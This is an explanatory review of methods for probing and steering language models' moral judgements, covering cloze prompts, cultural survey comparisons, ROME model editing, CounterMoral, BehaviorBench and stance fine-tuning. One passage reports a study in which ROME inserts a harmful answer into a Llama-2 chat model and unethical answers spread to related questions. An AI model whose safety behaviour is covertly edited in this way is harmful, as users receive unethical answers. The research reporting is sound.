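When the prompt named no country, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with the ratings that Schramowski and colleagues had collected online. With countries added, the correlation was 0.41 with the World Values Survey and 0.50 with the Pew survey. GPT-2-large reached 0.21 and 0.47 on the same surveys. Culture explains only part of the drop from 0.85, because the online ratings include many clear-cut actions, such as killing people, whereas the surveys cover more contested matters, which would be harder to predict even within one country.

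The models also matched the survey better for rich Western countries than for the rest. GPT-3 scored political violence and a man beating his wife as more acceptable in non-Western and poorer countries than people there had said. It scored homosexuality and divorce as less acceptable in rich Western countries than the survey did. Ramezani and Xu point out that an English text about another country's norms may come from someone who lives there or from an outsider, and readers can't tell which from the score.

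A model could still be useful if it identified which topics people disagree about. To test this, Ramezani and Xu compared the variation between countries in a model's scores for each topic with the variation in survey answers. On the World Values Survey, the medium-sized GPT-2 did fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. The much larger GPT-3 showed no significant correlation, and its scores implied that stealing property is more controversial than abortion.

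### One change of template

Ramezani and Xu repeated the test with "People in [country] believe [topic] is". This wording seems closer to what the surveys asked, yet GPT-3's correlation with the World Values Survey fell from 0.41 to 0.08. GPT-2-medium's fell to −0.26, so its scores tended to run opposite to the survey's. On the Pew survey, GPT-2-large's correlation dropped from 0.47 to 0.19, but GPT-3's rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54.

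Petroni and colleagues had also found that some templates work better than others, and argued that LAMA therefore gives a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains. This makes sense for facts, because if any wording reliably produces the right birthplace, the model must contain that information. The argument doesn't transfer easily to morals. We can tell which template is better only by comparing both with a survey, and where no survey exists, we can't tell which score to believe.

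BERT-type models are also inconsistent on plain facts. Safavi and Koutra report that these models typically give different answers to paraphrases of the same cloze prompt, although further training aimed at the problem helps a lot.

### What training on survey answers gained and cost

Ramezani and Xu then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the surveys. They turned each participant's answer into a sentence of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]", using up to 100 answers for each combination of country and topic. For the World Values Survey, this produced about 82,000 training sentences. They held out a fifth of the combinations, countries or topics and tested the model on the held-out part. The last column shows the correlation with the online ratings, which was 0.80 before fine-tuning.

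| Survey | Held out | Before | After | Online ratings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Combinations | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| World Values Survey | Countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| World Values Survey | Topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Pew | Combinations | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Pew | Countries | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Pew | Topics | −0.15 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The gains are large, but a new country isn't a very hard test. If people nearly everywhere condemn violence and are more relaxed about divorce, a model can do well on an unseen country just by repeating the average for each topic. New topics are harder, and on them the correlation with the World Values Survey reached only 0.51. The correlation with Pew was higher, but it was measured on just two held-out topics, so much of it could come from ranking those two correctly.

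Training also made every version match the online ratings less well. Ramezani and Xu describe this as a trade-off between knowing many cultures' norms and knowing English-speaking ones. The drop may be partly due to subject matter, since the training sentences were about topics like tax and divorce, while the ratings cover everyday actions like greeting a friend. Ramezani and Xu didn't try mixing the two kinds of data, which would show whether a model has to lose one kind of knowledge to gain the other.

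### Negation and misleading words

A model can complete a sentence correctly for poor reasons. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might just have learned which words tend to appear together. Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested this in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* by changing LAMA's sentences in ways that wouldn't fool a person.

First they added negations. BERT-large completed "Birds can ___" with "fly" at a probability of about 0.61, and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly" at about 0.74. On the Wikidata facts, inserting "not" left its first choice unchanged for roughly half of the sentences. The other four models they tested were mostly worse.

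Kassner and Schütze then put a misleading word in front of the sentence. The top completion for "Talk? Birds can ___" was "talk". They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100 per cent. Plausible wrong answers lowered it by about 83 percentage points on commonsense facts and by nearly 60 on most of the Wikidata facts. Much of the effect remained when 20 short neutral sentences separated the misleading word from the question. A random word, such as "Dinosaurs?" before a question about Munich, usually lowered accuracy less.

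Both problems matter for moral prompts. A model that ignores "not" might give "wrong" for both "Stealing is ___" and "Not stealing is ___", which would mean that it had linked a word to a topic rather than judged an action. A dilemma also usually contains many words that could act like "Talk?". The story about the sibling's homework mentions lying, trouble and fear before the question, and any of these could affect the word that fills the blank.

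Kassner and Schütze tested models from 2018 and 2019, and later ones handle small changes of wording far better. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features* used pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Each phrase was followed only by "is", and the 14 models tested leaned further towards positive words after the morally better phrase in 94 to 97 per cent of pairs. These models are still small by current standards, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Even BERT could learn negation after Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned it to classify sentences in an artificial dataset as true or false, and it then classified every unseen sentence correctly.

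### Is the association a moral one?

Even if a model responds to the act and not just to nearby words, its preference for "wrong" could express a general disapproval that also applies to bad manners or a foolish risk. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* examined this with 227 pairs of phrases. Some pairs differ morally, like the one about the crying child. Others differ in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, as with "verifying" and "trusting" a surprising statistic before citing it. A third group only describes things, such as a good or bad harvest. Five annotators, who didn't know which group a pair belonged to, confirmed the classification.

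The researchers had already identified the ten attention heads in each model that most affected moral answers. To measure a head's effect, they gave the model the worse phrase but replaced that head's output with the one it had produced for the better phrase, then measured how much the answer improved. They then asked what share of the total effect came from these ten heads, and whether that share was larger for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms.

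It wasn't, as the ratio between the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. The heads mattered for judgements in general. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them cut the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. When the prompt left out "morally", they were also just as involved in judging events that didn't concern anyone's conduct, such as winning or losing a raffle. They seem to help the models distinguish good from bad in anything that involves a person.

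This casts some doubt on the name "moral direction". In all 14 models, the researchers found a direction that separates good from bad by non-moral standards, and adding it to the model's internal state also made moral judgements more favourable. The verbs that Schramowski and colleagues used differ in friendliness and pleasantness as well as in morality, so their direction in BERT may also be a general one. Nobody has run the same test on it.

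The models represented which standard applied. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", they chose the annotators' category 81 to 92 per cent of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction linked to moral words weakened moral judgements by 2 to 11 per cent, and other judgements less or not at all. So the models contain something specifically moral, but it contributes little to their moral judgements.

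Cloze scores are also limited as evidence about a model's decisions. When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", removing the ten heads affected moral pairs more than removing any random set did in only 6 of the 14 models. Filling a blank with a word of praise or blame may therefore depend on partly different components from picking an action, so anyone who changes how a model fills in blanks has to check separately whether its choices have changed.

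### Rewriting an association

Because the same heads serve so many judgements, changing them to correct one moral answer would probably affect the others. Model editing usually has a narrower target, the place where the model links a particular subject with what follows it. Meng and colleagues introduced one widely used technique, rank-one model editing (ROME), in 2022 to change facts stored in a model.

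Suppose a developer thinks BERT's low score for eating meat is a mistake, finds the same tendency in a newer model, and wants "Eating meat is ___" to continue with "right" instead of "wrong". The first step is to find the layer that carries this association. The software runs the sentence normally and records the model's internal states, then runs it again with random noise added to the words "Eating meat", which makes "wrong" less probable. It then restores the recorded states one at a time. If restoring a certain layer makes "wrong" more probable again, that layer probably carries the association. For facts, this method tends to identify the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

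ROME treats part of this layer as a memory. A weight matrix $W$ receives a list of numbers $k$, the key, which represents the subject. It returns another list, $v = Wk$, the value, which contains what the layer contributes about that subject. For the edit, the software takes the key for eating meat, $k_*$, and searches for a value $v_*$ that would make "right" the top prediction. It then replaces $W$ with

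$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the value the developer wants and the one the layer now gives. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a large sample of ordinary text. Including it minimises the total change to the outputs for those keys, while still giving exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. The added matrix has rank one, like a LoRA addition with $r = 1$, but it comes from a formula rather than from many training steps.

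A two-dimensional case (with invented numbers) shows what happens. Let the first number in a value push the answer towards "right" if it is positive and towards "wrong" if it is negative, while the second carries other information. The layer starts with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key for eating meat is (1, 0), so its value is (−1, 0), which favours "wrong". The developer wants (2, 0). If $C$ is simply the identity matrix, the formula adds 3 to the top-left entry:

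$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Eating meat now gives (2, 0), as intended. Gardening, with the key (0, 1), still gives (2, 1) because its key is orthogonal to the edited one. But suppose eating humans has the key (0.8, −0.6), which is close to the key for eating meat because the two phrases share a verb and much of their meaning. Its value changes from (−2, −0.6) to (0.4, −0.6), so the model now leans towards calling cannibalism right.

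In general, the edit changes the value for any other key $k$ by

$$(v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction measures the overlap between the two keys, which is 0.8 for eating humans. It has the same role as $K(q', q)$ in question-answer fine-tuning. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so unrelated keys can overlap much less than in this example. Related acts are more difficult because the developer presumably wants the change to extend to eating chicken but not to eating humans, and the formula separates the two only if the keys happen to reflect that distinction.

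Even an edit that counts as reliable in *CounterMoral* may leave the model's advice about what to cook for dinner as it was.

Side effects do occur in practice. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert a single harmful answer into a Llama-2 chat model, then asked it other questions. As judged by GPT-4, the edited model often gave more unethical answers to questions on the same topic. On other topics, the share of unethical answers fell by up to 5 percentage points or rose by up to 10, depending on the topic of the edit, though each test had only 90 or 150 questions. We would expect harm to spread within a topic if related questions have overlapping keys. But ROME only controls one layer's output for one subject, and a chat model's refusals depend on much else, so the formula alone can't predict how far the damage will spread.

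### Norms inside and outside the model

A "knowledge base" can also be simply a written collection of norms stored outside the model. Software searches the collection for entries that fit the question and adds them to the prompt. The rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101 can serve this purpose, and AiSocrates retrieved some of its principles this way.

Safavi and Koutra describe a similar contrast for facts, between "closed-book" models, which answer from their weights alone, and "open-book" models, which can consult documents. A closed-book model did much worse on facts that weren't in its training data, while open-book models handled them better. The same is likely true of norms that are new or local. A hospital's policy on what nurses must report may not appear in any model's training text, but a single retrieved sentence can supply it.

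An external collection is also much easier to correct. If it contains "You should tell your parents when a sibling is struggling", someone can read that entry, see who wrote it, and replace it with one about keeping a sibling's confidence. Every other entry stays unchanged, which editing shared weights can't guarantee. The collection can also hold both rules, with a note on when each applies.

The search may find a rule that fits the topic but doesn't help, as happened with AiSocrates on one letter. A model may also fail to follow the rule it receives, as GPT-4 did with one of the policies in its prompt. The associations in the weights still influence how a model interprets a retrieved norm, and the model has only those associations to rely on when the search finds nothing. Developers can use cloze prompts to check these associations quickly before writing the rules. If a model's completions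 already agree with a norm across several wordings, a reminder in the prompt will probably be enough, but if they strongly disagree, the developer should test whether the model follows the written rule at all.

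## How do the methods compare when tested on the same moral judgements?

Most of the experiments so far tested one method on one set of questions, so we can't compare their scores directly. Ripa and Davies made a fairer comparison with CounterMoral, their collection of moral edits. They applied few-shot prompting, fine-tuning and model editing to the same judgements in the same model.

### The CounterMoral test

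Ripa and Davies had GPT-4 write the dataset, which covers four ethical theories: deontology (which judges actions by rules), utilitarianism (by their effect on well-being), virtue ethics (by the character they show) and care ethics (by how they respond to the needs of others). For each theory, GPT-4 listed 30 broad actions, such as "Telling the truth", and then about ten specific versions of each, such as "Being transparent in business dealings". This produced 300 specific actions per theory.

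GPT-4 also wrote a usual judgement of each action and an unusual one to replace it. Cheating on an exam changes from showing "dishonesty" to "creativity", and paying for an item that someone left behind changes from "generosity" to "interference". The replacements are deliberately odd because models already tend to give the usual judgement. Ripa and Davies reason that a method that can move models away from it could also make changes people actually want.

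Each edit was tested in four ways. Reliability is how often the new judgement becomes the model's top prediction for the exact sentence used in the edit. Ten other prompts reword the action ("Bending the rules during an exam demonstrates"), and ten reword the verb ("Cheating on an exam exemplifies"). Ten more describe different actions that deserve the original judgement. The neighbourhood score is the average change in the model's probabilities on these last ten prompts, so lower is better.

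### Five ways to make an edit

Three of the five methods change what the weights compute: ROME, LoRA and a simpler form of fine-tuning that adjusts one layer of the original weights. The other two, IKE and SERAC, leave the model unchanged.

IKE stands for in-context knowledge editing, which Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, developed for facts. The prompt states the new fact and includes demonstrations of how to use such statements. A moral version might run:

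> New fact: Breaking a promise demonstrates independence. Prompt: Breaking a promise demonstrates independence. New fact: Breaking a promise demonstrates independence. Prompt: Going back on your word demonstrates independence. New fact: Breaking a promise demonstrates independence. Prompt: Helping a neighbour move demonstrates kindness. New fact: Cheating on an exam demonstrates creativity. Prompt: Copying a classmate's answers demonstrates

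Copy demonstrations repeat the new judgement, update demonstrations apply it to a reworded sentence, and retain demonstrations keep the old answer for an unrelated sentence. Zheng and colleagues used 32 demonstrations, which a search program picked for their similarity to the edit. The model then computes $P(y \mid x, f, C)$, the probability of an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ given the new fact $f$ and the demonstrations $C$.

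IKE counts as few-shot prompting because it works entirely through examples in the prompt. Unlike the prompt about the nurse and the broken window, it also states the answer the model should give, so the examples only need to show when to use that answer.

Tests on facts suggest that demonstrations help mainly by stopping a new answer from spreading to neighbouring facts, which should stay the same. Zheng and colleagues first gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the new fact alone. The new answer became more probable than the old one for 91.0 per cent of reworded prompts, and adding 32 demonstrations raised this only to 95.2 per cent. On neighbouring facts, the model preferred the original answer 83.2 per cent of the time before any edit, 37.9 per cent with the new fact alone, and 77.0 per cent with the demonstrations added. However, according to *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context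 Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025), too many retain examples lengthen the prompt and can push a model back to its old answer.

SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced, adds a separate system around the model. It stores each edit in a list. When a question $x$ arrives, a small classifier $g$ estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to it. If the best match, $e^*$, reaches 0.5, a second small model $h$ answers in the light of that edit. Otherwise the original model $f$ answers as usual:

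$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} h(e^*, x) & \text{if } g(e^*, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one example, the edit was an instruction for a small chatbot to be positive about vaccines. One earlier answer had called them "a dangerous disease that should not be allowed". With the edit in the list, the sampled answers were favourable, though in one the chatbot added that it didn't know whether it had ever had a vaccine. SERAC resembles a written collection of norms outside the model, but developers must first train the classifier and the second model on examples of questions that do and don't fall under an edit.

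### What CounterMoral found

The table gives the scores for all 1,200 specific actions together. The model is GPT2-XL, a base model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Measure | Single-layer fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence (reliability) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Action reworded | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Verb reworded | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
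| Neighbourhood score (lower is better) | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0000 | 0.0027 |

Every method except single-layer fine-tuning made the edit itself almost perfectly, so the others differ in how far the edit generalized. ROME did well when the verb changed but badly when the action was reworded. It attaches the new judgement to the model's internal representation of one phrase, and "bending the rules during an exam" has a different representation from "cheating on an exam". This matters less for facts, because a reworded sentence about the Eiffel Tower usually still uses that name. Actions have no fixed names, which makes ROME a poor fit for moral judgements.

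IKE had the opposite weakness. Its score fell from 0.81 with a reworded action to 0.57 with a reworded verb. Ripa and Davies used its default settings and a sentence encoder trained on facts, so a prompt designed for moral judgements might do better. On the utilitarian edits, IKE beat LoRA on reworded actions, by 0.93 to 0.86. Some of these edits only replace one benefit with another, such as changing what funding wildlife conservation protects from "biodiversity" to "tourism". These are closer to the factual edits IKE was built for.

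LoRA had the best overall scores, but it is less clear that it learned the right thing. A model that had simply become more likely to produce the word "creativity" in general would also score well on every rewording of the cheating sentence. The neighbourhood score should detect this, but it probably can't. If GPT2-XL gives "dishonesty" a probability of 0.001 after a sentence about forging a signature, an edit that completely removes this association lowers the probability by only 0.001. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their test of side effects is limited. They first tried a standard measure, but it gave every method the same score.

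They also compared the probabilities GPT2-XL gave the usual and unusual judgements before any editing, and the result points the same way. For care ethics and virtue ethics, the gap was close to zero, so the model either rated the two judgements about equally likely or gave both almost no probability. In either case, edits in these two theories had little initial bias toward the usual judgement to overcome.

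The effects of fine-tuning on a single statement can spread too far. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on facts, GPT-J kept its original preference on only 11.9 per cent of neighbouring facts after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 78.5 per cent after ROME. LoRA might not be as bad, but CounterMoral doesn't rule out that it is.

Ripa and Davies conclude that model editing generally outperforms fine-tuning, except for LoRA, and that a model may spread moral knowledge more widely across its weights than it does factual knowledge. I have little confidence in either conclusion.

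Single-layer fine-tuning is a weak baseline because it often failed to learn even the exact sentence, and LoRA is itself a form of fine-tuning. The study also did not edit facts and evaluate the results with the same measures, which it would need to do to compare moral judgements with factual knowledge.

In the first of two smaller experiments, Ripa and Davies repeated ROME on the broad actions with Llama-2-7B. The score on reworded actions rose from 0.30 to 0.47, while the score on reworded verbs stayed about the same. In the second, they tried MEMIT, a relative of ROME that makes many edits at once. With 300 edits per theory, reliability was still 0.93, but the score on reworded actions was only 0.26.

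CounterMoral's main limitation is that each judgement is only a word or two long, so it tests only a small part of steering a moral answer.

### Editing whole decisions

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on questions about what to do. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from ten existing datasets, including parts of MoralChoice, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101. In one scenario, the model is asked how it would behave when discussing who contributed what to a group project, and the edit makes it share the credit.

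One study compared in-context editing with two methods that change a model's weights, ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning. In-context editing here means stating the desired answer in the prompt without demonstrations. Both weight-changing methods were consistently effective at steering models towards the answers labelled good. The effectiveness of in-context editing varied more between models, and it brought only limited gains on the ETHICS questions. In additional tests, LoRA was about as effective as the other methods that change weights. But in-context editing was the only option for the 20 proprietary models in the study, because their developers don't release the weights.

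Prompting looks less effective on BehaviorBench than on CounterMoral, where IKE succeeded on nearly every edit. But IKE adds demonstrations to the prompt, and the method tested on BehaviorBench does not. Neither study tested the same prompt with and without demonstrations, so we can't tell how much they would have helped on BehaviorBench.

The study also casts doubt on CounterMoral's near-zero side effects. A single edit could shift a model's accuracy on other moral scenarios while hardly changing its general abilities. For Llama-3-8B, no edit towards good behaviour changed the average score on any of four tests of knowledge and reasoning by more than 1.2 percentage points. Standard tests can therefore miss unintended changes to a model's moral answers.

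A wider shift towards "good" answers is welcome only if the labels are right. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. BehaviorBench labels refusing as the good action, but many informed people would disagree.

### Prompting and fine-tuning with a value stance

Agarwal and Choudhury compared prompting with fine-tuning on dilemmas where the right option depends on a stated stance. Their dataset has 12,000 dilemmas, 4,000 for each pairing of honesty, justice and autonomy. GPT-4o wrote them, and Gemini 3 Flash proposed corrections to about a third. Google Translate then produced Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese versions.

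In the prompting test, GPT-5-mini was told always to value one principle over the other and to answer only "A" or "B". The table shows the percentage of the time it chose the option that fitted that stance. The first column of figures shows how often it chose the same option in English when the prompt stated no stance.

| Stance | English, no stance | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi |
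|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over justice | 56.8 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 79.8 | 61.8 |
| Justice over honesty | 43.2 | 72.8 | 70.0 | 91.8 | 72.2 | 57.0 |
| Justice over autonomy | 69.5 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 95.5 |
| Autonomy over justice | 30.5 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 88.2 |
| Autonomy over honesty | 30.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 94.2 | 75.0 |
| Honesty over autonomy | 70.0 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 96.5 | 92.5 | 90.2 |

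The strangest result is in Hindi, where GPT-5-mini chose honesty over justice 64.5 per cent of the time without a stance, but only 61.8 per cent of the time when told to put honesty first. If the test used 400 dilemmas, as the percentages suggest, the drop amounts to 11 answers and could easily be chance. The prompt did have some effect, because the model chose honesty only 43 per cent of the time when told to put justice first. Still, a developer who tested the stance only in English would have badly overestimated how well it worked in Hindi.

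Agarwal and Choudhury used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on 3,200 dilemmas, repeated five times, with the option that fitted one stance as the target. The test prompts didn't mention the stance. The models scored more than 98 per cent on new synthetic dilemmas and more than 90 per cent on human-written ones. The human-written set has only 60 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of values, so a single answer changes a pair's score by five points. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, worked about as well.

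### Is prompting insufficient?

Agarwal and Choudhury conclude that prompting alone is insufficient and can't overturn entrenched biases, even in GPT-5-mini. Their results mostly contradict the second claim. In English, the model put autonomy over honesty 30.0 per cent of the time by default and 98.0 per cent when told to. Thirteen of the 30 prompted scores exceed 95 per cent, and for several of those the model had to go against its default.

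Prompting did worst on honesty against justice. An entrenched bias doesn't explain this well, because the model's default preference in English was weakest on that pair. Some of the dilemmas may be unclear and so badly labelled, since telling the truth can also seem the fair thing to do. But bad labels can't account for most of the errors in English, because prompting scored about 92 per cent in both directions on the Chinese versions of the same dilemmas.

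The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven. Agarwal and Choudhury prompted GPT-5-mini with one sentence and no demonstrations, but fine-tuned two much smaller models on 3,200 examples. The synthetic test dilemmas came from the same generator as the training dilemmas, which gives fine-tuning an advantage. The results support only the conclusion that a one-sentence prompt is not always enough and that small models can learn a fixed stance very well.

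A fairer test would prompt and fine-tune the same model. *MoVa* (2025) did this with GPT-4o-mini on a related task, recognising which moral values a text expresses. Fine-tuning on 50 or 300 examples often did worse than a carefully written prompt on kinds of text that weren't in the training data. The prompt still gave the best results in 12 of 20 comparisons against a version fine-tuned on 30,000 examples. Recognising a value is easier than choosing between two, but the result shows that fine-tuning a model doesn't always work better than prompting it.

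Fine-tuning beat a plain prompt in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), where models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. After LoRA training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, Qwen-3-14B's agreement with those people's other decisions rose from 58.03 to 76.67 per cent. A decision tree, a much simpler model, reached 77.56 per cent with the same data. When people could also choose to flip a coin, the tuned models learned to choose this option too, but mostly in the wrong cases. The untuned models saw no demonstrations, so this study can't show whether a few-shot prompt would have narrowed the gap.

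The task seems to matter as much as the method. Decisions about kidneys, like the fairness judgements in *Fair Like Us?*, depend on several details at once, so scoring 98 per cent on a single ranking of two values doesn't guarantee success on them.

### Reversing a learned stance

A developer who has trained a model to put honesty over justice may later need one that does the opposite. Agarwal and Choudhury tried to produce one by subtracting a task vector, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones ($\Delta_S = \theta_S - \theta_0$), from the original model, since adding that vector gives the trained stance. The resulting model produced unusable output, probably because training had also taught the required answer format, and the subtraction reversed that too.

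They therefore separated the two. For another pair of values, they took two models trained on opposite stances and averaged their task vectors. The opposing preferences should cancel out and leave mainly what the models have in common, the instruction vector $\Delta_{\text{instr}}$. They then removed this component from the first task vector:

$$\Delta_{\text{pref}} = \Delta_S - \frac{\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_{\text{instr}}}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{instr}} \rVert^2}\, \Delta_{\text{instr}}$$

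The reversed model keeps the instruction part and subtracts the preference:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \gamma_1 \Delta_{\text{instr}} - \gamma_2 \Delta_{\text{pref}}$$

A search on a separate set of dilemmas finds the best values of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

Suppose a model has only three weights (the numbers are invented). The first controls the answer format, the second favours honesty over justice, and the third favours justice over autonomy. Training on honesty over justice adds (2, 1, 0). Two models trained on opposite stances about justice and autonomy add (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), which average (2, 0, 0). Subtracting this average from the first vector leaves (0, 1, 0). With both $\gamma$ values at 0.5, the new model adds (1, −0.5, 0), so it still answers in the right format but favours justice over honesty. Subtracting the whole first vector would have added (−2, −1, 0)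 and ruined the format.

For the larger Llama model, the reversed versions kept at least 97 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, except on honesty and justice in Hindi, where they kept about 85 per cent. For the smaller model, they kept at least 80 per cent. This is good evidence that the models learned a preference that can be separated from the answer format.

Each dilemma has two options, so anyone with training data for one stance can swap the labels and fine-tune again for the reverse stance. The arithmetic instead needs two extra trained models and a search for the $\gamma$ values, which limits the work it saves. It is more useful to a developer who already has those models and wants to reverse several stances.

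The arithmetic also failed to combine stances. A model that puts honesty over justice and justice over autonomy should put honesty over autonomy, but combining the two preference vectors gave nearly random answers. The vectors were more than 80 degrees apart, so they had little in common. Developers can't assume that a model trained on two comparisons among three values will infer the third.

### Choosing a method in practice

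Few-shot demonstrations add text to every prompt, so their total cost grows with the number of questions the model answers. In one set of results from *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares prompts on moral and safety tasks, adding demonstrations raised GPT-4.1's average token use from 128 to 305 per question and its accuracy from 94.6 to 95.2 per cent. Demonstrations raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.4. Fine-tuning costs more at first but needs no extra text in each prompt.

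For a capable chat model, a stated stance is the easiest method to try first, provided the developer tests it in both directions and in every language users will speak. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a small model that has to apply one stable policy many times. ROME is hard to recommend for moral judgements as long as it fails so often when the action is reworded. The table sets out the practical differences between the methods. It also covers norms stored outside the model, which either a search program adds to the prompt or SERAC applies.

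| Method | Data needed | Cost | Access required | Persistence | Ease of inspection | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance in the prompt | One clear statement | A few extra tokens per question | Prompt only | Only while in the prompt | High: anyone can read it | Easy: reword or delete it |
| Few-shot prompting, including IKE | Usually 2 to 32 examples | Often about twice the tokens per question | Prompt only | Only while in the prompt | Fairly high, though the examples may fit several rules | Easy: replace or delete them |
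| Question-answer fine-tuning with LoRA | Dozens to thousands of pairs | A training run, then little or no extra cost | Weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service | Until someone removes the added matrices or retrains | Low: the pairs are readable but the learned change is not | Easy if the matrices are stored separately |
| Model editing with ROME | One new judgement per edit, plus ordinary sample text | A small computation per edit | Weights | Until someone restores or changes the weights | Low: side effects need separate tests | Easy with a saved copy of the weights |
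| Norms stored outside the model | Written norms, plus training examples for SERAC | A search per question, plus initial training for SERAC | Prompt for retrieval, surrounding software for SERAC | As long as the entry is stored and the system is in use | High: each entry is readable | Easy: change or delete one entry |

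## Do the changes carry over to new wordings, languages and situations?

Suppose a developer gets a model to answer "Tell the parents" in the homework dilemma. Users will describe similar problems in their own words, in other languages and with different details. They will also ask about matters unrelated to families or honesty. The developer needs to test each of these cases separately.

| Test | Example | What a well-steered model should do |
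|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same story in different words | Give the same answer |
| Another language | The same story in Hindi | Give the same answer |
| Morally relevant change | The parents are violent | Change the answer, if the stance makes the new fact matter |
| Unrelated topic | A question about savings accounts | Answer as it did before steering |

A good result on one test means little without the others. A model that always recommended telling the parents would score perfectly on paraphrases and translations, but it would give that advice even when the parents are violent. A model that steering had not changed would pass the test on unrelated topics.

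### New wordings

ROME edits in CounterMoral often failed when the action was reworded. Newer chat models also change their verdicts when a story is presented differently, even without steering.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post, all meant to keep the same conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and could decline to give a verdict. Each model judged the original post three times. The study counted a verdict on an altered version as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict on the original.

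They also left 100 of the original stories unchanged and varied how the model had to answer. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. The system prompt is a separate set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message.

| What changed | All four models | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5 | 7.1–8.2 |
| Nothing (any disagreement among three repeats) | 8.3 | 3.9–13.4 |
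| A persuasive sentence | 10.8 | 10.0–12.1 |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 22.5 | 11.0–39.0 |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8 | 13.0–30.0 |
| Point of view | 24.3 | 17.2–30.2 |
| Free-form advice instead of a fixed list of verdicts | 55.0 | 47.0–69.0 |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. That may be slightly too generous. Their baseline counts any disagreement among three runs, whereas a flip compares a single run with the majority, which should produce fewer disagreements by chance. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3 per cent of surface edits even though its three repeats disagreed on only 3.9 per cent of stories.

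Point of view has a much clearer effect. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts. Keeping the first person but removing the forum's jargon changed 21.3 per cent, so part of the effect may come from the story no longer looking like a Reddit post. The researchers acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly alter how responsible someone seems. Still, two reviewers agreed that all 100 altered stories they checked kept the central conflict.

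The figure for free-form advice should be treated with more caution. Another model sorted the advice into the five categories, and two human annotators who checked a sample agreed with each other on only 66.1 per cent of the labels, though they agreed 88.7 per cent of the time on whether the advice blamed the narrator at all. About a fifth of the free-form answers to the unaltered stories contained no verdict. Even so, the change in who got the blame was large. The models blamed only the narrator in 38.2 per cent of cases when they had to choose a verdict first, and in 9.2 per cent when they gave free-form advice.

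This matters for steering because most tests of steered models use the same answer format as the training data. A model that has learned to choose "Tell the parents" from two options may give different advice to a teenager who describes the problem without listing options.

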